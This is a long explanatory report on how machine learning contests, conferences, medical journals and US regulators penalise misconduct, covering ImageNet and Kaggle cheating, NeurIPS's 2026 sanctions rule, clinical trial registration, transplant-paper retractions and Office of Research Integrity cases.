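A score on a finite test is partly luck. At an error rate of about 4.6% on 100,000 pictures, chance alone gives the result a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submits 200 equally good programs that make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will appear about 0.18 points better than it really is, and the team can report that one.

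This effect grows slowly with the number of submissions, though. With the 48 that the rules allowed, the luckiest program would already have gained about 0.15 points. Baidu's programs were probably so alike that they failed on many of the same pictures, which would make the gain from luck smaller. Picking the best of 200 scores therefore does not explain Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google.

The greater danger is that a team can learn from each score. In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme version of this, in which someone who knows nothing takes a test of 100,000 yes-or-no questions. They submit 200 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and then answer each question by a majority vote of the 200 sets. The final score will be about 51.4%, whereas the best single set of guesses would typically get about 50.4%. The gain comes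 from information the scores revealed about the hidden answers, so it would vanish on a new test.

If Baidu's engineers kept each change that raised the test score and dropped each one that lowered it, their program would gradually have adapted to the 100,000 test images. Nobody knows how much this contributed to the 4.58% result, but the organisers did not need to know, because the breach had made the result impossible to compare with anyone else's.

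### Hidden answers in the PetFinder contest

In 2019 the Malaysian animal charity PetFinder.my held a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants had to use a pet's online listing to predict how quickly someone would adopt it. A team called Bestpetting won the $10,000 first prize.

Months later Benjamin Minixhofer, a competitor who had offered to help the charity use the winning program, found that the team had obtained many of the test answers and hidden them in its code. The code looked up the true answer for about one pet in ten, few enough to keep the score believable. Without these answers, the team would have finished around 100th. In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned one member, Pavel Pleskov, who apologised and offered to return the prize money.

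The Kaggle cheating was deliberate fraud, which is worse than making too many submissions, and it nearly succeeded. It was discovered only because somebody tried to use the program, long after Kaggle had announced the winners. The threat of losing a prize does little to deter cheats who expect nobody to read their code.

### Why contests revoke more readily

Contest organisers write their rules in advance and can often prove a breach with evidence they already hold. ImageNet's organisers had the server's records, and Kaggle had the winning code. To prove misconduct, NeurIPS would have needed ByteDance's internal files or one party's account in a lawsuit.

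A contest prize rewards only a score. Someone who gets that score by breaking the rules has not earned the prize, so the organisers can take it back without judging anybody's character. The rule-breaking also harms specific teams, those ranked lower that would otherwise have won. In the VAR dispute, by contrast, even the critics accepted the paper's results. The nearest equivalent to cheating in a contest would be an award-winning paper with falsified measurements, and NeurIPS's own principle of scientific merit would require it to reconsider that award.

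It is hard to determine whether a major machine learning conference has ever rescinded a paper award. The open letter cited no precedent, and the conferences do not seem to keep a public record of withdrawn honours. ICLR withdrew a lesser honour in 2026 when it cancelled a paper's oral presentation. A conference that wanted a clear power to revoke awards could include one in its call for papers, specifying which kinds of misconduct count, which body must establish them, and how long after the ceremony an award can be revoked.

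## Shutting out whole institutions: NeurIPS and US economic sanctions in 2026

In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would exclude every institution under US economic sanctions, then withdrew most of the exclusion four days later. The exclusion was far broader than revoking a prize or banning an author, which affects a handful of people. It was a matter of legal compliance, not a punishment for research misconduct. It is still the best recent test of whether a venue can exclude organisations, because so many researchers refused to go along with it.

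### The rule of 23 March

The NeurIPS foundation is a non-profit corporation registered in California, so US economic sanctions bind it even when it holds its conference in Sydney. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), the handbook of 23 March originally said that the law prohibited NeurIPS from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. NeurIPS therefore could not accept their papers.

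The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers economic sanctions. The tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. The table shows two of them and an export-control list that caused a similar dispute in 2019.

| List | Agency | Effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | OFAC | Freezes assets and bars Americans from any transaction, including services | Militants, drug traffickers |
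| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | OFAC | Bars Americans from trading the companies' securities | Huawei, SMIC |
| Entity List | Department of Commerce | Requires a licence for certain exports to the organisation | Huawei |

Only the SDN list could justify refusing to review a paper. By linking to the general tool, NeurIPS treated a ban on trading securities as a ban on academic services. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* pointed out that this excluded Huawei, a past NeurIPS sponsor. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found dozens of Chinese organisations in the database, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

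The press confused the lists too. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, wrote that the SDN list included about 873 Chinese entities. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described Huawei as being on that list. Readers of either could easily have concluded that NeurIPS had no choice under US law.

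### Four days of protest

On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a national society for computer scientists, called on researchers in China to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals, which Chinese universities use when they decide on promotions.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for scientists and engineers, condemned the rule the next day and acted on 27 March. According to its *Statement* (2026), CAST would no longer accept applications for money to attend the conference, or count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements when researchers applied for its projects. A Chinese scientific society could still evaluate such a paper, and CAST would recognise the result, so researchers could still get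 credit for the work itself.

Individuals also withdrew. Caixin Global's digest reports that Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign declined to review for the first time since 2020, and that two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent turned down senior roles. The computer scientist Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore also refused to review, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Tan had no tie to a listed institution and was not a citizen of a country under US sanctions, but called the rule "an absurd policy that unfairly harms researchers".

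NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, soon after CAST's statement, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and wrote that it had never meant to restrict participation more than the law required.

The timing suggests that the boycott hastened the correction. The episode is weaker evidence that a boycott can defeat a rule the organisers want, because the law did not require the restriction and NeurIPS said it had never intended it. Researchers outside China had also objected, so the Chinese societies were not the only source of pressure.

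### The restriction that remains

NeurIPS still refuses papers from anyone on the SDN list. According to *Institutional Eligibility*, it also refuses papers from any person or institution it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It will consider papers from institutions that are only on other lists. Baptista reports that the rule in earlier years also covered the SDN list, so the apology roughly restored the old position.

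The revised text does not define affiliation, so an author cannot tell whether the rule covers a professor with a part-time post at a listed institute or a student who spent a summer there. The text also places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury Department. The error is small but awkward, because NeurIPS rewrote the passage to correct a legal mistake.

It is uncertain whether US law requires even this much. No court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The law exempts finished publications from US economic sanctions, but the exemption may not cover reviewing and revising a paper before it is finished. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting people under these sanctions speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service, though only under narrow conditions.

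An older decision also favours publishers. The Transmitter reports that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek the government's permission to edit papers by researchers in embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. According to Caixin Global's digest, the decision allowed ordinary peer review and copy-editing, but substantial rewriting or co-authorship could still break the law. Because the decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, it may not protect a conference that reviews work from an organisation on the SDN list.

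Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born researcher at King's College London, thought NeurIPS should at least tell people whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. He would also accept moving conferences out of the United States, which for NeurIPS would mean moving the foundation itself.

### Huawei's reviewers at the IEEE in 2019

The IEEE, an engineering society, had made a similar mistake in 2019. On 16 May, the US Department of Commerce added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List (IEEE, 2019). The IEEE responded on 22 May by restricting Huawei employees' roles in editing and reviewing papers.

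Sixth Tone's *IEEE Walks Back Restrictions on Huawei-Affiliated Scientists* (2019) describes a strong backlash among Chinese academics. On 2 June, eleven days after its first statement, the IEEE lifted the restrictions. By then the Department of Commerce had clarified that export controls did not apply to the society's publishing, according to the South China Morning Post. The IEEE said it had been stricter at first only to protect volunteers and members from "legal risk", in a passage quoted in *No ban*.

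That explanation probably fits NeurIPS too. A society may be penalised if it excludes too few people, whereas excluding too many mainly harms the people excluded. Cautious lawyers will therefore favour the broader rule unless the people it excludes can make it damaging to the society, as Chinese researchers did in both cases.

The IEEE could rely on an answer from the government, whereas NeurIPS corrected its own reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* concludes that the 2026 correction is more fragile, since NeurIPS could change its reading again if OFAC enforced the law differently. This seems overstated for Huawei, because a ban on trading a company's securities has nothing to do with reviewing its papers. The worry is fairer for researchers with loose ties to an organisation on the SDN list, who depend entirely on what NeurIPS considers a reasonable belief.

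### A cancelled oral presentation at ICLR

Three weeks after the NeurIPS apology, ICLR reportedly withdrew an accepted paper because of US economic sanctions. The paper, *cadrille*, by Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues, describes a model that turns images, text or 3D scans into programs for computer-aided design. Its acceptance is well documented, since it has a page on ICLR's website and their arXiv preprint is marked as an ICLR 2026 oral.

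The evidence for the withdrawal is much weaker, because Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* relies on a social media post and ICLR does not appear to have commented publicly. By this account, five reviewers gave the paper scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 6, and the conference accepted it on 26 January. On 18 April the program chairs desk-rejected it because the authors had named RAIRI, a Russian AI institute, as the place where they did the work. Machine Heart reports that OFAC had added the institute to the SDN list in August 2024.

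Some commenters suspected that the authors had hidden this affiliation, because it appeared on the preprint but not in the submission. Machine Heart gives the innocent explanation that authors submit papers anonymously and add their institutions only to the final version. If so, the chairs learned of the problem after the reviewers had finished. A conference could avoid this by checking authors' OpenReview profiles at the start. NeurIPS already requires authors to keep their affiliations there up to date and may desk-reject the papers of those who don't.

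The legal difference between the two cases is a simpler explanation for why NeurIPS gave way and ICLR stood firm than the fact that China matters more to machine learning than Russia does. NeurIPS had gone beyond what the law required and could retreat safely, while ICLR, if the report is accurate, was dealing with an institute on the SDN list. A boycott cannot make a conference do what its lawyers consider a crime. However, a Russian researcher cited by Machine Heart said that similar exclusions had affected several Russian teams since NeurIPS 2025, and they attracted far less attention than the four-day rule on Chinese companies.

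### What NeurIPS stood to lose

NeurIPS depends heavily on researchers in China, but estimates of their share of its papers conflict. The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, a tool that maps AI research, in which China overtook the United States at NeurIPS 2025 and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland Chinese institutions at only 12% to 15% of accepted papers, but gives no source. If China led with 15%, the United States would have had less, and other countries would have had at least 70%. Yet The Wire China describes China and the United States as dwarfing the rest of the world in AI research, so China's share is probably well above 15%.

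A broader measure includes people who studied in China and then moved abroad. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* cites an estimate by The Economist, based on a sample, that about half of the papers at NeurIPS 2025 involved researchers with a Chinese academic background. Many of these researchers work at American universities and companies that the rule would not have covered, but it might have covered some of their colleagues or former teachers.

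NeurIPS also depends on its reviewers, who numbered more than 20,000 in 2025, along with over 1,600 area chairs. It does not publish their nationalities. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* treats the loss of reviewers as the most direct threat, because a conference can adjust to fewer papers but not to a shortage of reviewers. Whether there would be a shortage depends on who leaves. If Chinese institutions supplied a quarter of the papers and a quarter of the reviewers, and all of them withdrew, each remaining reviewer would have about as many papers as before. The greater danger would be researchers who submitted papers but refused to review, or area chairs who resigned halfway through the review process.

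The damage to the conference's standing would be harder to repair. Acceptance at NeurIPS is valuable because authors compete with the best work in the field. If the largest contributing country stayed away, acceptance would mean less, even for authors who had never considered joining the boycott.

Chinese sponsorship also matters to NeurIPS. ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor in 2025, according to KrASIA. But Chinese researchers had no formal say in the rule, since the 2025 board had no members from mainland Chinese institutions. The strongest objection they could make was to refuse to take part.

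### How long a boycott lasts

The boycott continued after the rule ended. The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its position after the apology. In May, researchers in China were still debating whether to submit papers. One of them called it "a rather difficult decision" because his co-authors worked in several countries and had different priorities. A former NeurIPS area chair said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" in China and harm their careers.

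A boycott like this works partly because it penalises people who ignore it. Without penalties, each researcher would do best to submit a paper while others stayed away. But the penalties also make the boycott a troubling check on a conference's power, because the researchers whose access CAST was defending could lose funding or recognition for using it.

Official disapproval does not always keep Chinese researchers away. CCF recently moved IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, from its A list to its B list. Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Leiphone concluded that people may overrate the list's influence. Some authors had probably begun their papers before the downgrade, but the figures suggest that NeurIPS could have survived removal from the list more easily than a lasting refusal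 to review.

NeurIPS does not appear to have published its 2026 submissions by country, so outsiders cannot tell how many authors stayed away. Relations have not broken down entirely. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Liu is the first scholar based at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue.

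### If the target were one company

A conference that excluded a single company for misconduct would probably meet less resistance. Tan and others objected because the US government had chosen the targets and nobody had accused the researchers of misconduct. They would have less reason to defend a company that had falsified results or rigged reviews. Baidu, for example, apologised when ImageNet's organisers excluded its team in 2015.

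A single company also supplies fewer papers and reviewers than a country. NeurIPS would lose almost nothing by excluding a start-up with three papers a year, but excluding Google would lose it papers, reviewers and perhaps sponsorship. Google was the top contributor to NeurIPS until 2025 and employed some of the foundation's board members. CAST might also support a Chinese company that was excluded, particularly if researchers in China doubted the evidence.

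NeurIPS would have to supply that evidence itself. With US economic sanctions, the government decides who is on the list and the conference only has to read it correctly, though even that proved difficult. To punish a company for misconduct, NeurIPS would need to investigate, hear the company's defence and justify its decision, possibly in court, and it could not cite a legal obligation in answer to critics.

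NeurIPS would also need to decide who belongs to the company. For conflicts of interest, it asks people to list every affiliation from the past three years, including sabbaticals and consulting one day a week. If it used the same definition for a ban, it would exclude academics who had advised the company briefly and former employees who had left in protest. If it counted only current staff, the company could still publish through university partners. Either way, most of the people it excluded would have had no part in the misconduct.

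The penalties listed in the NeurIPS handbook avoid this problem because they apply to individuals and their papers, and none bars a whole company. One of them, informing the offender's home institution, depends on the employer disapproving of what its employee did, so it would achieve little if the company had ordered the misconduct.

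## Medical journals and the registration of clinical trials

In 2005 a group of medical journals stopped considering clinical trials, which test treatments on people, unless the organisers had listed them in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule changed how the world's largest drug companies behaved, even though the journals excluded none of them. It influenced researchers before a study began, whereas most sanctions in machine learning punish something a researcher has already done. There is enough data to judge how well researchers complied.

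### Trials that nobody heard about

If a company tests a drug in six trials and publishes only the two that went well, doctors who read those papers will think the drug works better than it does. In *Clinical Trial Registration*, DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues (2004) warned that results are especially likely to stay hidden when they threaten someone's financial interests. Nearly all of them edited medical journals, and they admitted that journals share the blame, because editors prefer trials that show a large effect and have little interest in inconclusive ones.

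Researchers had been arguing about trial registration for some thirty years, according to *The ICMJE and URM*. Public concern grew after safety problems emerged with the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller rofecoxib (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*). A 1997 US law already required the registration of some trials, mainly tests of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. The National Library of Medicine opened a website for them, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Registration was otherwise largely voluntary, and registries held only a small proportion of all trials.

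### The editors' rule

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced its rule in September 2004 in an editorial published simultaneously by its 11 member journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. Any trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to be in an acceptable registry by the time the first patient enrolled. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. None of the 11 journals would consider a paper on a trial that missed its deadline.

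An acceptable registry had to be free to the public, searchable, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and run by a non-profit organisation that had a way to check the data. At the time, the editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov. They exempted early tests of a drug's toxicity or of how the body processes it. For exploratory trials, each editor could decide case by case during the first two years.

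Companies and researchers resisted registration at first because they feared it would be a burden and stifle competition, according to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008). Some companies registered their trials but revealed almost nothing, entering "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues responded in *Update on Trials Registration* (2005), four months before the September deadline. They adopted a list of 20 required items from the World Health Organization (WHO) and warned that they would treat blank or uninformative entries as inadequate.

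### The rush to register

Zarin and colleagues, who worked at the National Library of Medicine, compared the registry's contents on 20 May and 11 October 2005. The number of registered studies rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, with a spike in the weeks around 13 September. Most of these studies tested a treatment or other intervention, and the table shows who had registered them.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
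|---|---|---|
| US government bodies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

The number of trials from universities and similar organisations rose almost eighteenfold. By October, all 20 drug companies with the highest US sales had registered trials.

The study had no comparison group, and companies faced other pressures that summer, including a bill in Congress to widen compulsory registration. But neither a bill nor a drug scandal would explain a spike at the editors' deadline. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports a similar peak in a Japanese registry around September 2005, although Japanese researchers had little reason to respond to a US bill. The types of trial registered also suggest that the journals caused the increase. The 1997 law required companies to register only trials conducted under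 a US application to test an experimental drug, but registered company trials outside that category rose from 77 to 1,348.

The rush included a large backlog, since the September deadline applied to trials that had begun earlier. After the peak, registrations in Japan fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. The 73% increase is therefore good evidence that researchers responded to the threat, but it doesn't show what share of new trials they later registered.

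The threat also improved the entries. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 records did not name the drug. By October, Merck had corrected all but one of these and added 52 new records, all of which named the drug. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer improved less, and still gave no drug name in 21% and 11% of their records, respectively. The 1997 law had required companies to fill in the drug name field but had not specified how informative they must be, so the registry's staff could do little about vague answers.

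### Changing the goal of a trial

Registration is also meant to make researchers commit to a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. If a trial measures ten things, one of them may improve by chance, and the researchers can then present that one as what they had meant to test. A reader can catch this by comparing the paper with the registry entry, but only if the entry is specific and the researchers wrote it before they saw any results.

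Many entries in 2005 failed the first condition. Companies left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the trials they registered between May and October. Zarin and colleagues examined 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies and found that only 31% named a specific measure and a time for taking it, such as deaths from any cause at 30 days. Another 17% were as vague as "clinical response", which would let the authors choose almost any measure later.

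Late registration breaks the second condition, because the researchers may already have results from their first patients. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, cite evidence that authors sometimes hide the delay by changing a trial's start date in the registry to a date after registration.

### Editors who published late trials anyway

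After 2005, many journals still published trials that broke the rule. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of trials in ten leading journals were unregistered. A systematic review cited by Blanco and colleagues used a stricter test, whether trials were registered before the first patient enrolled, and found that 3% of published trials passed in 2009 and 21% in 2013. More recent studies found rates of 59% in rheumatology and 69% for trials in Switzerland.

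*Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* found that, among the COVID-19 trials it examined, 69% of those in journals that follow the ICMJE's rules met the registration deadline, compared with 26% of those in other journals. Some of this gap may exist because careful researchers send their work to stricter journals. Even in the stricter journals, nearly a third of the trials did not clearly comply.

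Blanco and colleagues followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without registering them properly in time. The researchers had registered 146 of the trials late, by a median of 193 days, had not registered 23 at all, and had put seven in a registry that the ICMJE does not accept. *The BMJ* published one of the 176, after its authors explained that a mistyped email address had delayed their registration by a few days. Other journals published 154 more, so 88% of the trials were published, typically within a year of their submission to *The BMJ*.

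Of the 155 published trials, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 papers openly admitted the fault. In 2021, *The BMJ* also began asking authors whether they had registered in time. Of the 72 who had registered late and answered, 60 said they had registered in time. Some probably misunderstood the question, or relied on US law, which allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. But that allowance would excuse only about one in ten of the late registrations.

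The ICMJE cannot check whether journals apply its rule. It used to list the journals that claimed to, but stopped in April 2025 because of doubts about the list's accuracy. Blanco and colleagues argue that lax editors weaken the penalty and give researchers less reason to comply. Their figures support this, since an author who registered late and was turned away by *The BMJ* still had an excellent chance of publishing in a respectable journal. The figures don't measure how common late registration is, because the study began with papers that editors had already flagged.

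### Making companies report results

A registry entry shows that a trial exists, but not how it ended. The journals had no way to force out the results, because refusing to publish a paper is no threat to a company that wants to keep it secret. Congress dealt with this in a 2007 law. With a 2016 regulation that put it into practice, the law requires the organisers of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, whether the results are good or bad, according to the National Law Review. It took practical effect only for trials due to report after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*

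The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), estimates that no results have been posted for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering about 3,000 trials.

The FDA can fine offenders over $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data* (2026), and its guidance mentions possible criminal prosecution. In practice it has mostly sent letters. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists those eight formal notices and records no fines for them. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to penalties, according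 to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. It sent two more noncompliance letters in October 2026, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

Almost three in ten of these trials have no posted results, despite a law with large fines, while the editors' rule, which Zarin and colleagues described as "not legally binding", led to thousands of registrations in one summer. The two figures measure different things, and posting results takes more work than registering a trial, but the comparison suggests that a legal penalty adds little pressure if nobody expects to pay it.

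### Why researchers complied

The rule worked largely because it required registration at the start of a trial, when nobody knows how the trial will turn out. A company that hoped to publish a success therefore had to register every trial that might become one. If the journals had asked for registration when authors submitted a paper, companies could have kept hiding their failures by registering only the trials they wanted to publish.

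The strength of the threat also depended on how much researchers wanted to publish in these journals. Academics need papers in leading journals for their careers, and companies want doctors to read about their drugs there. The rule was hard to avoid because the editors acted together and many other journals soon adopted it, though lax enforcement later made avoiding it easier.

Registering a trial was also easy. The registry already existed and was open to trials from any country, so researchers only had to fill in a form and could run the trial as planned. The main drawback was that competitors could see their plans, but the editors judged that greater public trust would make up for this. Even a small administrative burden may matter, however. In the *BMJ* study, trials with no declared funding had odds of failing to register in time about five times as high as those of trials with non-profit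 funding, perhaps because they had fewer staff to handle the paperwork.

An editor can check compliance by comparing the trial's registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. The check takes minutes and requires no judgment about anyone's motives, which makes the lapses since 2005 harder to excuse. Blanco and colleagues suggest that journals print both dates in every paper and have editors, not reviewers, verify them.

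Legislation then strengthened the rule. Before the editors acted, Congress already required some trials to be registered, and in 2007 it extended the requirement to reporting results, which journals could not compel. That year the ICMJE began accepting the WHO's network of registries, so researchers no longer had to depend mainly on an American website.

### Research on organs from executed prisoners

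Transplant medicine had a stricter rule that journals largely ignored. International ethical standards forbid publishing research that uses organs from executed prisoners, who cannot freely consent to donate them. In February 2019 Wendy Rogers, a professor of clinical ethics at Macquarie University, and colleagues published a review of 445 studies of transplants in China, covering 85,477 operations. They found that 412 (92.5%) did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 439 (99%) did not report that the donors had consented.

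Only 33 papers addressed the source of the organs. Nineteen of these denied using prisoners' organs, which was hard to believe because they included a total of 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. Rogers and colleagues called for journals to retract more than 400 papers pending an investigation of each one.

*PLOS ONE* and *Transplantation* retracted 15 papers within about a month, according to Retraction Watch's *Stem cell researchers lose two more papers, making three*. The total later reached 30 retractions and 13 expressions of concern (notices warning readers of unresolved doubts about a paper). Retraction Watch's *Journals have retracted or flagged more than 40 papers from China* reported that all but two of these 43 actions came after the review. Retractions then slowed. By October 2025, journals had retracted only 44 of the 445 papers, about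 one in ten, and at least 17 expressions of concern from 2019 and 2020 were still in place, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025).

The journals that did act put the burden of proof on the authors. In a 2019 retraction notice, *PLOS ONE* wrote that the researchers had denied using prisoners' organs and said that every donor or family had consented, but had supplied no documents when asked. An August 2026 retraction notice concerns a study of liver transplants performed between 2002 and 2007, whose authors did not answer the publisher's questions. The editors also found duplicated graphs, so the ethical complaint exposed possible scientific faults too, as had happened with the Linux paper.

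This rule is harder to enforce fully than trial registration because an editor in another country could not trace an organ to its donor. But dates alone would have raised doubts about any paper on Chinese transplants from before 2010, and a journal could have required a statement about donors before sending a paper to reviewers. Of the 445 papers, 324 (73%) reported approval from an ethics committee, which may have reassured reviewers. But the study in the 2026 notice had approval from two hospitals and the consent of its patients, and still gave no information about the donors.

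Nobody had taken responsibility for asking. Rogers told *The Guardian* (as quoted by Gizmodo) that leading researchers were not putting pressure on China, and that "Everyone seems to say, 'It's not our job.'" The ICMJE had made asking the job of editors, named the journals that would enforce its registration rule, and set a date for enforcement to begin.

Strict enforcement might still have achieved less than it did for trials. Researchers often run a trial in order to publish it, whereas surgeons perform transplants to treat patients. Many of the Chinese papers reported operations from years earlier, so refusing to publish the papers would not have stopped those operations. But it could have denied the authors credit and made it harder for hospitals to build an international reputation on transplants whose donors they would not account for.

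## Penalties for misconduct in biomedicine beyond the journals

Journals can reject a trial or retract a paper, but employers, funders and governments can impose heavier penalties on biomedical researchers who fabricate data. In the United States, a university investigates the complaint, a federal office reviews the result, and the government can bar the researcher from receiving public money. A few offenders have gone to prison. These bodies can secure laboratory records and punish researchers far more severely than a conference can, but they rarely impose the heaviest penalties, and cases often take years.

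### From allegation to penalty

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees allegations of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in research funded by federal health agencies, mainly the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A university can receive this money only if it has promised ORI that it will investigate such allegations.

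The eCFR, the official online edition of the federal regulations, describes what the university must do. An official first checks that the allegation is credible and falls under the rules. The university then has 90 days for an inquiry into whether the evidence justifies a full investigation, and 180 days for the investigation. Investigators must interview the accused, the accuser and any relevant witnesses they can reach. They must also secure the laboratory's records, if possible before the accused learns of the allegation.

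The eCFR's evidence rules require the university to show that misconduct more likely than not occurred. This is a lower standard than the "clear and convincing evidence" that the ACM required in the ISCA case. If the accused knowingly destroys records after hearing of the allegation, that counts as evidence of misconduct.

ORI reviews the university's file and may run its own analyses. It can close the case, settle it, or send the accused a charge letter with its findings and proposed penalties. The accused then has 30 days to contest the letter before an administrative law judge. Penalties listed in the eCFR include a reprimand, supervision of the person's federally funded work, and exclusion from advising the health agencies. The department may also end a grant or try to recover the money. Another official decides separately on debarment, which applies to the whole federal government.

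### Seventeen years at Rice University

In May 2009 Abhinav Tiwari, a graduate student at Rice University, was revising a paper with Ariel Fernández, a professor of bioengineering. Retraction Watch (2026), drawing on a judge's summary, reports that Tiwari moved an image in one figure and found a different one underneath that did not support the paper's hypothesis. Fernández assured him that the results were legitimate. Tiwari checked the other figures, concluded that many came from other people's papers on unrelated experiments, and told the university.

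A Rice panel found that Fernández had acted intentionally. He had given it conflicting accounts of who did the experiments, at one point saying that people at the drug company Eli Lilly had done them all. The panel never checked this with Lilly, because Fernández threatened to sue for defamation if it told anyone there about the allegations. So the threat of a lawsuit may keep even an investigator with access to the records from following a lead.

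Rice sent ORI a 92-page report in June 2010. In a settlement that year, Rice paid Fernández $240,000 and agreed to end its investigation without formal findings or penalties, and he agreed to leave in 2011. The settlement left ORI free to act, but Fernández did not receive its charge letter until November 2022. He asked for a hearing. Three judges handled the case in turn, and in May 2025 the last ruled against him without a hearing, finding that the undisputed facts were enough.

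The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found that he had fabricated or falsified results in 12 published papers, four unpublished manuscripts, a presentation and three grant applications. His debarment began on 25 March 2026 and will last 15 years. ORI said it would notify the journals that published 11 of the papers, which need retraction or correction. A journal had retracted the twelfth in 2006.

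Fernández denies everything, blames Tiwari for the fabrication, and says officials revived a closed case because he had argued in 2021 that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory. As evidence he produced an email purportedly from an NIH researcher, but the NIH told Retraction Watch it believes the email is not authentic. The judge cited his lack of remorse as one reason for a long debarment. Lack of remorse is commonly considered in sentencing, but it would count just as much against an innocent person who refused to confess.

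The NIH grant that funded the research, worth about $1.2 million, ran from 2005 to 2008. Fernández had left Rice almost 15 years before the debarment began, and he made it clear to Retraction Watch that he did not care about being debarred.

### How often ORI finds misconduct

The table combines figures from two reports by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some of the cases ORI closed had begun in earlier years.

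| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| University investigated and found no misconduct | 31 | 43 |
| University found misconduct, ORI made no finding of its own | 43 | 82 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

In 2025, ORI closed 84 cases in which universities had found misconduct, and it made its own finding in only two of them. ORI can decline to make a finding if it considers one unwarranted or the university's penalty sufficient. The university's decision still stands, but ORI does not publish the researcher's name or the penalty.

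ORI usually makes about ten misconduct findings a year. In 2025 it reported two, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025), which links the drop to staff cuts and leadership turnover at ORI. ORI had made three more findings by May 2026.

The six findings of 2024 led to two debarments, five supervision plans and six exclusions from advisory work, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Several people received more than one penalty. Penalties usually last three years. A study of 343 ORI cases from 1993 to 2023 found that 65% ended with three years of supervision or debarment, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. A few researchers received penalties of seven years, ten years or life.

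The same study found that penalties were heavier for more serious misconduct and lighter for people who admitted it, with no sign of bias by race, gender or academic rank. Ferric Fang, one of the study's authors, suggested in Retraction Watch's *What analyzing 30 years of US federal research misconduct sanctions revealed* (2023) that a three-year penalty may be a real hardship "without necessarily being career-ending".

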